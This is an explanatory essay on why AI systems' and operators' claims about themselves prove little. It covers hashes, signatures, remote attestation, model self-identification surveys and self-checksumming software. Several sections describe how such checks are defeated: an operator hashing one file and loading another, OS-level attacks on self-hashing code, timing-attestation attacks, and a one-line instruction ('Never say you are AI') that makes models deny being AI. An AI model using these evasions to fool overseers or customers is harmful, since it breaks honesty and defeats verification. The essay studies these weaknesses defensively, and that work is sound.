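# The limits of self-attestation in AI provenance and integrity claims

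## What a system's claim about itself can prove

In self-attestation, a system or the party responsible for it makes, measures or signs a claim about that system. In artificial intelligence, such claims concern which model is answering a question, which files a developer released, what code a server is running, or where a text or image came from. Most people use large models on other people's servers and see neither the files nor the machine, so they have to trust much of what the operator tells them. The relying party is whoever must decide whether to act on the claim, such as a customer, a regulator, an auditor or sometimes another program.

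Suppose that a company sells access to a language model over the internet, and that its website promises a certain named model, unmodified, behind a safety filter. That promise holds four claims, and different parties are in a position to make them:

- The weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a model) are those that the named developer released. Only the developer knows at first hand what it released. The company can say that its own copy is the same.
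- The code that loads the weights, passes requests to them and applies the filter is the code that the company describes. The company makes this claim, or the supplier whose software it uses.
- The machine that is answering this customer now has loaded those weights and that code. The company makes this claim too, although the owner of the data centre or the maker of the processor may be able to support it.
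- The reply is what the model and the filter produced from the customer's request, and nobody changed either the request or the reply on the way. Here the customer usually has the company's word alone.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a company may have the right weights on its disks but use a cheaper model to answer requests at busy hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists similar failures for a public agency that scores grant proposals with a language model: staff may deploy the wrong model or scoring rubric, the model may receive an altered version of the proposal, or an insider may change the scores afterwards. The word "unmodified" is also ambiguous. A company that leaves the weights alone but puts hidden instructions before every request could use the word in good faith, and a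 customer could reasonably object.

### Hashes, signatures and measurements

Checking the claim about the weights means comparing two files, usually by their hashes. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from data of any size. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice a file that differs by a single bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a workable way to build a second file whose SHA-256 hash matches that of a given file. Two people with copies of a model hundreds of gigabytes in size can therefore check whether the copies are identical by comparing 64 characters.

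A hash is useful only next to a reference value, the hash that the relying party expects to see. A case from November 2026 shows the comparison at work. According to AhnLab's *Software Supply Chain Attack via the Official SoftwareOK Website* (2026), a report by a South Korean security company, somebody had tampered with installers on the official site of SoftwareOK, which offers free Windows utilities. For version 12.85 of one of them, Q-Dir, AhnLab gives one genuine hash and two malicious ones:

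| Installer | SHA-256 hash (first and last eight characters) |
|---|---|
| Genuine | f6ed3755 … a975706d |
| Tampered, one variant | 434b67dd … a356ecd8 |
| Tampered, another variant | 8ac6901a … bcee4f48 |

AhnLab found that the hashes of some downloaded installers did not match those posted on the download page. A user who compared them would have had good reason to stop. Running the program gave no such warning, because the tampered installers started the real utility while fetching remote-control malware in the background. AhnLab also found signs that malicious files reached people updating an existing copy, who had no reason to visit the download page.

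The comparison worked because the posted values no longer matched the files. But an intruder who can change a download link can usually change the hash printed beside it, as *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* points out, and the malicious file will then match. That blog post discusses an attack on 20 February 2016 in which intruders made a backdoored version of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and changed the links on the project's website to point to it. Accounts differ on whether they also replaced the posted hash. *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, from the technology site ghacks, reported that they did, while CenturyLink's *The Linux Mint Backdoor* says only that they could have. CenturyLink also reports that the disk image contained its own list of hashes, and that the attacker had prepared a new version of that list but never substituted it for the original.

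Clement Lefebvre, who leads Linux Mint, explained in the comments under the project's announcement that the alarm came so fast because the hashes were in many places and people found that they contradicted each other. He added that an encrypted (HTTPS) connection would not have helped, since the server would have delivered the same false information through it. When one reader asked how anybody could confirm the hashes in the announcement itself, he pointed to a copy on an outside mirror, together with a signed list.

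A digital signature is a mark on data that only the holder of a private key, a secret number, can make. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and a hash of the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Linux Mint's *How to verify ISO images* separates an integrity check, in which the user hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with a published list, from an authenticity check, in which the user tests the signature on that list. An intruder who controls the website can rewrite the list but cannot sign the new version if the project keeps its private key on another machine. Linux Mint was signing its lists in 2016, but *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* noted that the download page did not mention the signatures.

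A valid signature proves only that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signer may have been wrong about what the bytes contain, or may have stolen the key. Users also have to get the public key from somewhere, and one commenter under the Mint announcement noted that an attacker could swap the link to the key as easily as the link to the file. He suggested that known members of the community sign the project's key with their own, so that a newcomer would not depend on one web page. Developers can sign model weights in the same way as disk images, and the same limits apply.

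Hashes and signatures on files leave open what a machine has actually loaded. For that, engineers use a measurement: a hash of code or data taken at the moment of loading. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, a set of tutorial slides, show how a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip, accumulates measurements while a computer starts up. The chip holds a value H that begins at zero. Before each new program starts, the software already running hashes that program and sends the hash m to the chip, which then computes

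H(new) = hash( H(old) followed by m )

After three programs, the chip holds hash(hash(hash(0, m1), m2), m3). Changing any of the programs or their order changes the final value. A malicious program that starts third can add further entries, but it cannot remove the entry about itself, because that would require running the hash function backwards. Asokan and Paverd list as one of the scheme's drawbacks that it covers only the initial loading, so the measurement does not change if an attacker takes over a program that is already running.

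### Who measures, who vouches and who decides

In remote attestation, one machine sends another checkable information about its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in this procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard. The right-hand column below applies the roles to the company with the named model.

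| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state | The server that runs the model |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a policy and issues a result | An auditor, or a checking service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do in the light of the result | The customer |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the processor |
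| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that the verifier expects | The developer of the weights and the publisher of the code |

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the part of an attester that measures from the part being measured. In their example, a computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. Each stage produces the claims about the next, so, in their words, "Claims are not self-asserted". Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, however, and the verifier accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it. Such a component is a root of trust, which a check relies on but cannot test. Every method of checking has a root of trust, which may be an organisation instead of hardware.

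The RFC allows one organisation to fill several roles. In the example, the company could run the server, publish the expected hashes and operate the verifier. Even if every message followed the architecture, the customer would learn little more than was already on the website. A later draft, the IETF's *RATS Endorsements* (2026), lets the attester suggest how to compare its evidence with the reference values, but gives the verifier's owner final authority over the policy for appraising that evidence.

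In *Attestation*, Coker, Guttman and colleagues had earlier set out five principles for designing attestation systems. The evidence should be fresh. Comprehensive information about the target should be accessible. The target or its owner should be able to limit what it discloses. Claims should have an explicit meaning, so that an appraiser can reason from several of them together. The mechanism that produces the evidence must itself be trustworthy.

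Freshness matters because an honest answer from last month doesn't establish the system's state today. To ensure freshness, the verifier usually sends a random number, which the attester must sign along with its evidence. The principles of comprehensive information and limited disclosure conflict. Bicakci's grant agency wants to hide its model and rubric from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their proposals to them, but an appeal board needs to know which model and rubric the agency used. A hash eases the conflict because the board can compare it with an approved value without seeing the weights.

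It is easy to underrate the need to state explicitly what a message means. Asokan and Paverd open their tutorial with a sensor message giving a temperature of 23.5 degrees Celsius and a timestamp, and ask what it means. They then ask again, supposing that the message came over an authenticated channel that nobody can tamper with. The channel shows which device sent the number, but malware on the device could have invented it, or someone could have held the sensor over a radiator.

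### How much a passed check is worth

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(check passes, if the claim is true) ÷ P(check passes, if the claim is false)

To use it, the relying party states its opinion beforehand as odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

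Suppose an honest service passes a check 99% of the time and a dishonest one passes it 98% of the time. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01, so a customer who thought the service was 50% likely to be honest should raise that to only 50.3% after it passes. If a dishonest service passed only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 99 and the customer should be 99% sure. Vendors often advertise only the honest service's pass rate, which is 99% in both cases. How much a pass proves depends mostly on the dishonest service's pass rate, which is harder to find out because somebody has to try to cheat the check.

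Repeating the check helps little. With a ratio of 1.01, the customer would need about 453 passes in a row to reach 99%, even assuming that each pass is independent of the last. A service that has found a way around the check will normally get around it every time, in which case later passes add nothing to the first. A failure is more informative than a pass. An honest service fails 1% of the time and a dishonest one 2%, so a single failure halves the odds that the service is honest.

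The ratio also depends on whom the relying party suspects. A match is very strong evidence that the file is genuine if intruders would replace only the file, but it is no evidence if they would also replace the posted hash. If half of them replaced both (again an invented figure), a tampered file would match half the time and a match would have a ratio of about 2. A mismatch is far more informative under either assumption, since a genuine file should fail only if it was damaged in transit. Linux Mint's *Verify your ISO image* tells users to download the file again if the hashes do not match.

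### Three questions for any check

Relying parties seldom have real figures for the formula, but they can still ask three questions. These apply both to a hash on a web page and to an attestation report, which is a measurement signed inside protected hardware.

Birkholz and colleagues require that the component being measured be unable to give false information to the component that measures it. If the company's own serving program hashes the weights and reports the result, a modified program can report the expected 64-character hash. Honest and dishonest services then pass equally often, so the ratio of their pass rates falls to 1.

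The reference value should come from an independent source, meaning that whoever could have altered the file could not also have altered the value. A second page on the same server does not qualify. The outside mirror Lefebvre sent his readers to was better, and the signature on its list was better still for anyone who already had the project's public key.

A technically sound check can still fail to establish what the relying party wants to know. Bicakci writes of his own design, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." It can show that the declared model and rubric processed the proposal, but the agency needs separate audits and human reviewers to find out whether the scores were fair. Similarly, a matching hash can show that the company in the example runs the safety filter it published, but a customer who wants to know whether that filter stops dangerous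 requests has to test it.

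## Asking a model what it is and what it wrote

A customer who doubts the company's promise can easily ask the service which model it is, and people act on the answers. Users of Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, once got it to say that OpenAI had developed it, and some concluded that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and attributed the answer to training data that many developers share, as Li, Zhuang and colleagues recount in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024).

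### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software runs the text so far through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. After the question "Who are you?", a name gets a high probability either because it followed similar questions in the training examples or because it already appears in the text the model is processing. No step in this computation hashes the weights or looks up a version number, and nobody has found a way for a model to get the hash or the version number by itself.

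The model's name is often in the system prompt, instructions that an operator places before the conversation and that users normally don't see. Anthropic's *System prompts* page shows that the prompt for the Claude website and apps included Claude Haiku 4.5's name and version. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) don't get that text, but Anthropic offers a sample sentence they can add if they want the model to identify itself correctly: "The current model is Claude Opus 4.8." A developer could add the same sentence to the system prompt of any other company's model.

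When a model confidently explains how it knows what it is, the explanation deserves no more trust than the model's original answer. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a blog post from March 2026, quotes two such explanations from models made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 Thinking said its identity was a property of its weights, training data and architecture. Kimi K2.5, which had introduced itself as Claude, conceded in one conversation that it couldn't inspect its own weights. Kimi K2.5 was right about that, but both models produced their answers in the same way, as likely continuations of the text.

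### How often models give the wrong name

In 2026 a researcher asked 190 models short questions about their identity. The researcher reached 180 of them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies, and ran the other ten directly. Each model got eight questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. It answered each question five times in each language with no system prompt, giving 320 answers per model.

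Some hosts add hidden instructions. To avoid these hosts, the researcher sent very short messages and checked how many tokens each host counted. A host that counted more than ten for "hi" was probably adding text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then picked out the name or maker given in each answer. Only a name from outside the model's official family counted as wrong, so a Claude model that named the wrong version of Claude was not marked wrong.

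About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers were wrong. A minority of models produced nearly all the errors, and the median model erred in less than 1% of its answers (at most three out of 320). Errors were least common in English and most common in Japanese, but the pattern varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Opus 4.8 also erred significantly more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own service.

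The March post, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, reports a smaller sweep of 102 models, with 56 requests to each in English and Chinese. It gives the number that named another model at least once as 36 in one place and 38 in another, a little over a third in either case. The rise to 60% in the later sweep doesn't show that models got worse, because the share that err at least once depends on how many times each model is asked. A model that errs independently in 0.5% of its answers has a 24% chance of erring at least once in 56 answers and an 80% chance in 320. The March sweep also searched the models' written reasoning for wrong names, which the final answer might not repeat.

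Li and colleagues tested 27 models in 2024 with 77 questions and found what they call identity confusion in seven, or 26%. Their broader definition included false statements about a model's abilities or background, and they stopped questioning a model after its first error. The problem was common across models in all three studies, but their headline percentages are not comparable.

### Wrong names and copied models

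A wrong name often leads people to suspect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If those outputs include Claude introducing itself, the new model may learn to introduce itself the same way. The suspicion is most reasonable when a model keeps giving the same wrong name. In the 190-model sweep, Claude accounted for about 95–100% of the wrong names from Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities, and the most common made up less than half. It seems never to have firmly learned any name, and its answers don't point to a particular source.

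According to the March post, Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If true, this would explain Kimi's answers. The answers are weaker evidence of distillation, because a model can pick up the same name from ordinary web pages. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, most online text about AI assistants concerned ChatGPT, and nearly every new assistant gave that name. A reader replying to the post added that some models trained on text from before 2022, and never taught a name, call themselves Siri or Alexa, though presumably nobody distilled either one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in answer to another. If distillation were the explanation, Claude would have to have been trained on the outputs of both.

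Li and colleagues tried to test for copying by giving models the same questions and comparing how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two sizes of GPT-2 had very similar results, while models that misidentified themselves differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. They concluded that the wrong names came from hallucination rather than reuse. This result counts against the simplest suspicion, that a company was reselling another developer's model under a new label. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers could still use a different mix of nouns and verbs.

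A correct name does not rule out training on another model's outputs either, because developers can correct the name without removing anything else the model learned from those outputs. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly and asked follow-up questions when a model evaded. Kimi K2.5 directly gave a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, and its successor K2.6 did so in 11%. The rate fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the later versions more firmly on their identity, but the paper does not confirm this. Spark had also changed by the time Li and colleagues tested it, and it answered every identity question with the same correct paragraph.

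If a model consistently gives the same wrong name for itself in several languages, that is a reason to check its training records or compare its outputs in detail with those of the model it names. The wrong name alone can't show whether the model was deliberately distilled from the other one or trained on many chats that other people had published.

### How far "I am Claude" should move a customer

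Suppose the company promises Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the customer suspects it is substituting LongCat 2.5, a preview model from the Chinese company Meituan. *Data Explorer*, from ZenMux, which sells access to many companies' models, reports 50,700 answers from 48 models that were asked in ten languages who they were. Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as Anthropic's in 96.7% of its answers, and LongCat 2.5 did so in 41.2%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.967 ÷ 0.412, or about 2.3. A customer who thought the two models equally likely should move from 50% to 70% confidence in Sonnet 4.6 on hearing "I am Claude".

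The result changes a great deal with the suspected substitute:

| Suspected substitute | How often it names Anthropic | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Sonnet 4.6, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Never; 0.3% assumed | 322 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.3% | 13 | 93% |
| LongCat 2.5 preview | 41.2% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.9% | 0.97 | 49% |
| Any model told to say it is Claude | 95% (invented) | 1.02 | 50.4% |

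Kimi K3.1 Pro never named Anthropic in about 1,000 answers, but a true rate as high as about 0.3% could easily give that result, so the table uses that figure. Haiku is a smaller model from the same family as Sonnet, and a company might well choose it to save money. Because Haiku names Anthropic slightly more reliably than Sonnet, the answer "I am Claude" is very weak evidence for Haiku over Sonnet.

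The last row matters most when the customer suspects deliberate substitution. *RealityTest*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how strongly a short instruction can change such answers, although it tested whether models disclosed being an AI, not which model they were. It put questions from real people to 17 text models and six speech models. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt cut disclosure rates to between 3% and 27% across all models. Claude Opus's rate fell from close to 90% to below 5%. An operator who has swapped the model can just as easily add a sentence about its name.

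Even without such an instruction, rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. In ZenMux's tests, Sonnet 4.6 was right in every Chinese answer but in only 83.6% of the French ones, whereas the errors in the March sweep, which used English and Chinese, were in Chinese. Tencent's Hy3 preview identified its maker in 98.2% of answers in simplified Chinese and 0.9% in French. ZenMux does not state whether its tests used a system prompt. A customer should ask in a language with available figures and treat even those figures as approximate.

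### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

People also ask chatbots where a text came from. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' assignments into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its answers. The university later cleared several of the students. ChatGPT couldn't search other people's conversations, so it could base its answers only on the pasted text.

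*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then judged every text, first answering yes or no to whether the text was its own, and then choosing the author from a list of all ten.

Since each model had written a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would score 90% on the first task. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never identified a text as their own, even when it was. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of all the texts as its own, and Gemini did so for most of the long ones. On the second task, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models attributed 94% of the short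 texts and 97.7% of the long ones to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40%. Telling the models the ten candidates in advance made little difference.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. They tended to treat GPT and Claude as the best writers and to credit them with anything well written. In one case GPT-5 took a phrase to be typical of Claude, but Gemini had written the text and used that phrase more often than Claude did. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship, in which case the test would understate the models' ability to recognise their own writing.

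St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, investigated why earlier experiments disagreed. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code, and found that the results depended heavily on the form of the question, with models generally doing better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one alone. Models also tended to claim the better text as their own. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

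Some models can recognise their own writing by more than its quality. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally capable model, 21 of 23 test configurations came out above chance in one version of the two-text task. But a teacher has only one essay and no second text to compare it with, and a model that judges by quality would wrongly claim a good student essay as its own. St. Amand and colleagues also trained models to claim another model's writing as their own, and the false claims carried over to kinds of question not included in the training.

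Research on model internals shows that models process their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. In simple tests, Llama 3.1 70B could also report that someone else had written the opening of its reply. It used a separate mechanism that compared the text with what the model had been about to write. That comparison depends on the current conversation, so it doesn't help the model tell whether it wrote an essay from elsewhere.

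A model can also mark text as "my side of the conversation" regardless of who wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports such a mark in 13 of 25 open models. Anyone who controls the conversation can put text in the model's role, so, as the paper points out, that text need not come from the model.

Even so, the text contains evidence of which model wrote it. An outside classifier described in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* identified the right author among five chatbots 97.1% of the time, and *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reports a test that matched 701 of 756 single answers to the right model among 51.

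### When asking is useful

Asking a model what it is helps catch honest mistakes. ZenMux found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified its maker correctly in every answer, so a deployment of it that answers "I am ChatGPT" is probably misconfigured. Someone may have connected the application to the wrong service or left an old system prompt in place. An operator who upgrades from Opus 4.8 but forgets to update the version named in the system prompt will get the old version number from the new model. In each case, the operator can find the cause with little effort by checking the configuration.

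The operator should compare the model's answers about its identity with those of a copy they know to be correctly set up, using the same questions and languages. A wrong name is no cause for alarm if the model often gets its name wrong anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers to ZenMux.

If someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, a "yes" is strong evidence that they are, because people seldom claim to be an AI. A denial is weak evidence because the text models that AISI tested disclosed that they were AI at rates from 8% to 92%, depending on the model, even when people asked directly.

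## Programs that hash themselves

An ordinary program can read its own code from memory and hash it, but a language model cannot hash its own weights when someone asks what it is. In self-hashing, a program hashes its code while it runs and compares the result with a value its developer stored in it beforehand. If the two differ, the code has changed, and the program can stop.

Developers adopted self-hashing largely to protect programs from the people who run them. A company that sells films or games, for example, wants its copy protection to keep working on the computer of a customer who may want to remove it. In *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance*, van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005) call this the hostile host model, in which the attacker controls the operating system and every other program on the machine, and the protected program must still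 detect tampering. An AI service presents the same difficulty when a customer doubts the company running it, because the party under suspicion controls the computer that performs the check.

### Networks of checks

Van Oorschot and colleagues consider the simplest design, which has a single hashing routine, trivial to defeat. Anyone who can alter the program can disable the routine, skip it, or make it always return the expected answer.

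In 1996 Aucsmith proposed a better-defended version. A small component inside the program decrypts its own code as it runs, encrypts it again afterwards, and checks digital signatures on the rest of the program. This is slow, and the component has to run often to be useful.

Around 2001 and 2002, two groups replaced the single check with a network of small, fast ones. These used checksums, which are short values like hashes but quicker to compute and easier to forge. In Horne and co-authors' design, each "tester" computes a checksum over one section of the program. The sections overlap, so the testers also cover one another, and a large program may contain hundreds of them. To change one instruction without detection, an attacker would have to disable nearly all of them at once. Chang and Atallah proposed a similar network of "guards" and reported only a slight increase in running time.

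Horne and co-authors also made the program depend on its checksums. The program can use a checksum in a later calculation, which goes wrong if the code has changed, instead of comparing it with the right value and displaying an error. Ideally the failure comes much later and looks unrelated, so that the attacker cannot trace it back to the tester. Software can insert all of this when it compiles the program, and the finished program needs no special hardware.

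### Hashing one copy and running another

These designs all assume that the code a program hashes is the code the processor runs. Let D(x) be the bytes the program gets when it reads memory address x as data, and I(x) the bytes the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from the same address. The checksum depends on D(x) and the program's behaviour depends on I(x), so the check works only if

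D(x) = I(x)

In 2005 Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji showed, in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, that whoever controls the operating system can make the code a program reads when it hashes itself differ from the code the processor executes. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory locations using tables that the operating system maintains. Most modern processors handle these translations separately for instructions and for data, mainly for speed. An altered operating system can use that separation to send the processor to modified code when it executes an address, and to an untouched copy when the program reads the same address.

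Every checksum in the network is then correct, because each one is computed from the original code. The attacker does not have to find or understand the testers, so hiding them better does not prevent the attack. The altered operating system does not have to be tailored to the program either, so one tool can defeat every self-hashing program on that system. The program cannot inspect the translation tables or the operating system's code.

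Wurster and colleagues demonstrated the attack on UltraSparc and x86 processors and expected it to work on Alpha. They at first thought it impractical on PowerPC, AMD64 and ARM, but found a more general version before the paper appeared. The longer paper by van Oorschot and colleagues extends the claim to all six processor families, although they had implemented only two variants and had not finished every part of the x86 one. On UltraSparc, the attack slowed the program by less than 0.1%.

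The result was so damaging because the attack had low overhead. Attackers could already defeat self-hashing with an emulator, a program that imitates a processor in software and can easily treat the two kinds of access differently. But emulation is slow and may make a game or a video player unusable.

Van Oorschot and colleagues considered some defenses. A program could check the intermediate results of its calculations instead of its code, or keep moving its code and data around in memory. They judged both difficult to add to existing software or too slow for many uses.

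Later in 2005, Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger described a fix with less overhead in *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code*. Their program overwrites one of its own instructions and then tests whether the change takes effect. An untampered machine has only one copy of the code, so the processor runs the new instruction. If an attacker has set up a separate copy for the program to read as data, the write reaches only that copy and the processor keeps running the old instruction. The test added less than a microsecond to each checksum on three processor families. The researchers acknowledge that it does not stop attackers who use slow emulation or specialised hardware. An emulator, for example, can apply every write to both copies. Someone who pirates games may not accept the loss of speed, but the operator of an AI service owns its machines and could use either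 method.

### Timing the answer from outside

Another approach, software-based attestation, leaves the decision to a remote verifier, which asks a machine for a checksum of its memory and measures how long the answer takes. Researchers developed much of this work for small devices such as wireless sensors. Francillon (2010) writes in *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* that these are hard to check because they lack dedicated security hardware and often nobody can physically reach them.

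In SWATT, an early scheme by Seshadri, Perrig, van Doorn and Khosla, the verifier sends the device a random challenge. The device uses the challenge to read its memory in an unpredictable order and computes a checksum of the contents. The order changes each time, so the device cannot prepare the answer in advance. If its memory contains malicious code, the device has to check whether each read would touch that code and, if so, supply the original bytes instead. This adds a little time to each read, and over many reads the delay becomes large enough to measure.

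Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, brought the idea to an ordinary computer with an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. A small routine on the machine under test computes a checksum over its own code, using the random number, and returns it.
3. The verifier rejects a late answer. If the answer is on time, it compares the checksum with one computed from its own copy of the routine.
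4. The routine hashes the program that the verifier actually cares about, again using the random number, and sends the result.
5. The routine starts that program in an environment it has set up to keep other software from interfering.

The routine in step 2 must be as fast as possible, because an attacker who found a quicker way to compute the same checksum could use the time saved to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues therefore built the routine from simple operations such as addition, made each block of code depend on the result of the previous one, and tried to leave the processor no idle capacity for extra instructions. They also used Pioneer to protect a program that repeatedly hashes the core of the Linux operating system. The program detected every publicly known rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system) for Linux 2.6.

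Pioneer has a real advantage over a measurement taken at start-up. The verifier can repeat the test at any time, so it can catch changes made after the software was loaded. The guarantee depends on several conditions, however:

- The verifier knows the exact hardware, including the processor model, its clock speed and the delay in reading memory. Nobody has overclocked the processor or replaced it with a faster one.
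- The machine gets no outside help. A faster computer with a clean copy of the code could otherwise compute the right answer and pass it back.
- The delay between the two machines is predictable, and the verifier knows which machine sent the answer. Seshadri and colleagues suggest joining them with a cable.
- No faster way to compute the checksum exists. They acknowledge that proving this is an open problem.

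These conditions interact, as some invented figures show. Suppose that cheating makes the checksum 2% slower and that network delays vary by 20 milliseconds. If an honest checksum takes 100 milliseconds, cheating adds 2 milliseconds, which the verifier cannot distinguish from network delay. If it takes 10 seconds, cheating adds 200 milliseconds, which the verifier can detect. But a processor 5% faster than the verifier expects would finish even the cheating version in about 9.7 seconds, less than the 10 seconds expected of an honest machine.

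Asokan and Paverd call the ban on outside help "adversarial silence" and conclude that timing-based schemes suit only "one-hop" networks, where nothing lies between the verifier and the device. Customers of AI services are far from this setting. They seldom know which processors the company uses, many nearby machines could help the server, and requests cross the internet and wait in queues.

Timing checks also proved vulnerable on the small devices for which researchers had designed them. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) examined schemes that rely on tight time limits and schemes that rely on leaving malicious code no free memory to hide in, and presented two general attacks. One used a return-oriented rootkit, which makes a device run fragments of its own legitimate code in a new order. The other compressed the legitimate code to make room for something else. They also broke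 SWATT and schemes based on a related method, ICE, with attacks specific to each, and argued that both would be difficult to fix. They ran all of these attacks on commercially available sensors.

Work on software-based attestation has continued despite this. *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, proposes it for devices in factories, infrastructure and hospitals that have to respond within fixed times. A long checksum that occupies the whole processor, as Pioneer's does, would suit such a device poorly.

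### When an AI agent prints its own hash

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and act on their output. If a customer asks an agent to prove what it is, the agent may reply with a convincing string of 64 characters. The string's value as evidence depends on where it came from.

If the agent ran a hashing program, the string is the hash of whatever file that program read. The weights of a hosted model are normally on the provider's servers, while the agent's commands run on the customer's computer or in a separate workspace, so the program cannot reach the weights. It can hash the scripts and settings around the agent, which may be useful for other reasons. Even when the weights are on the same machine, the operator can have the program hash one file and load the model from another, without altering the operating system.

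If the agent ran no such program, it wrote the string as it writes any other text. A random guess would match a given SHA-256 hash with probability 1 in 2^256, so an invented hash will be wrong. If the hash is right, the agent copied it from somewhere, and a substitute model could copy it just as easily. A log of the agent's commands can show whether the agent computed the hash, but if the operator keeps the log, the customer is again relying on the operator's word.

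### Hashing weights on the GPU

The software that loads a model can hash the weights, unlike the model itself. Usually a server's main processor (CPU) does this before copying the weights to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out two drawbacks. Hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, which discourages operators from repeating the check. An attacker with access to the GPU's memory or the connection to it could also change the weights after they are checked but before they are used.

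Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose computing the hashes on the same GPU that will run the model. For large models they use a Merkle tree. The software divides the weights into chunks and hashes each one, then hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. With 1,024 chunks combined in pairs, the tree has ten levels above the chunk hashes, so when one chunk changes, the software recomputes only that chunk's hash and the ten above it. According to the paper, this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

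Even when a GPU speeds up the hashing, the operator is still making the claim, because the operator's software chooses which data the GPU hashes and reports the result. The design treats the host operating system as untrusted. For protection, it relies on Intel TDX, a hardware feature that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server, and on TDX Connect, a planned extension of TDX to GPUs. The paper lists faster hashing as available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as available only once TDX Connect arrives.

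The paper's sample model loader computes a hash and then sets a field called "integrity_verified" to true without comparing the hash with a reference value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys, so without keys, any file it can hash will pass. The loader also reads the file once to hash it and opens it again to load the model into the CPU's memory, so someone could still swap the file between the two steps. The paper's separate algorithm for very large models does compare the root hash with an expected value. An operator adopting the scheme would need to add that comparison to the loader, using an expected value from the model's developer.

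### Catching accidents, and moving the measurer out of reach

Self-hashing is good at finding accidental damage because a failing disk or an interrupted copy does not also rewrite the checking routine. Random corruption would go undetected by even a 32-bit checksum only about once in 4.3 billion cases, and by SHA-256 essentially never. An operator with 200 servers can have each one hash its weights at start-up and quickly find the three that still hold last month's version. The operator has no reason to deceive itself, so it can rely on a passing check.

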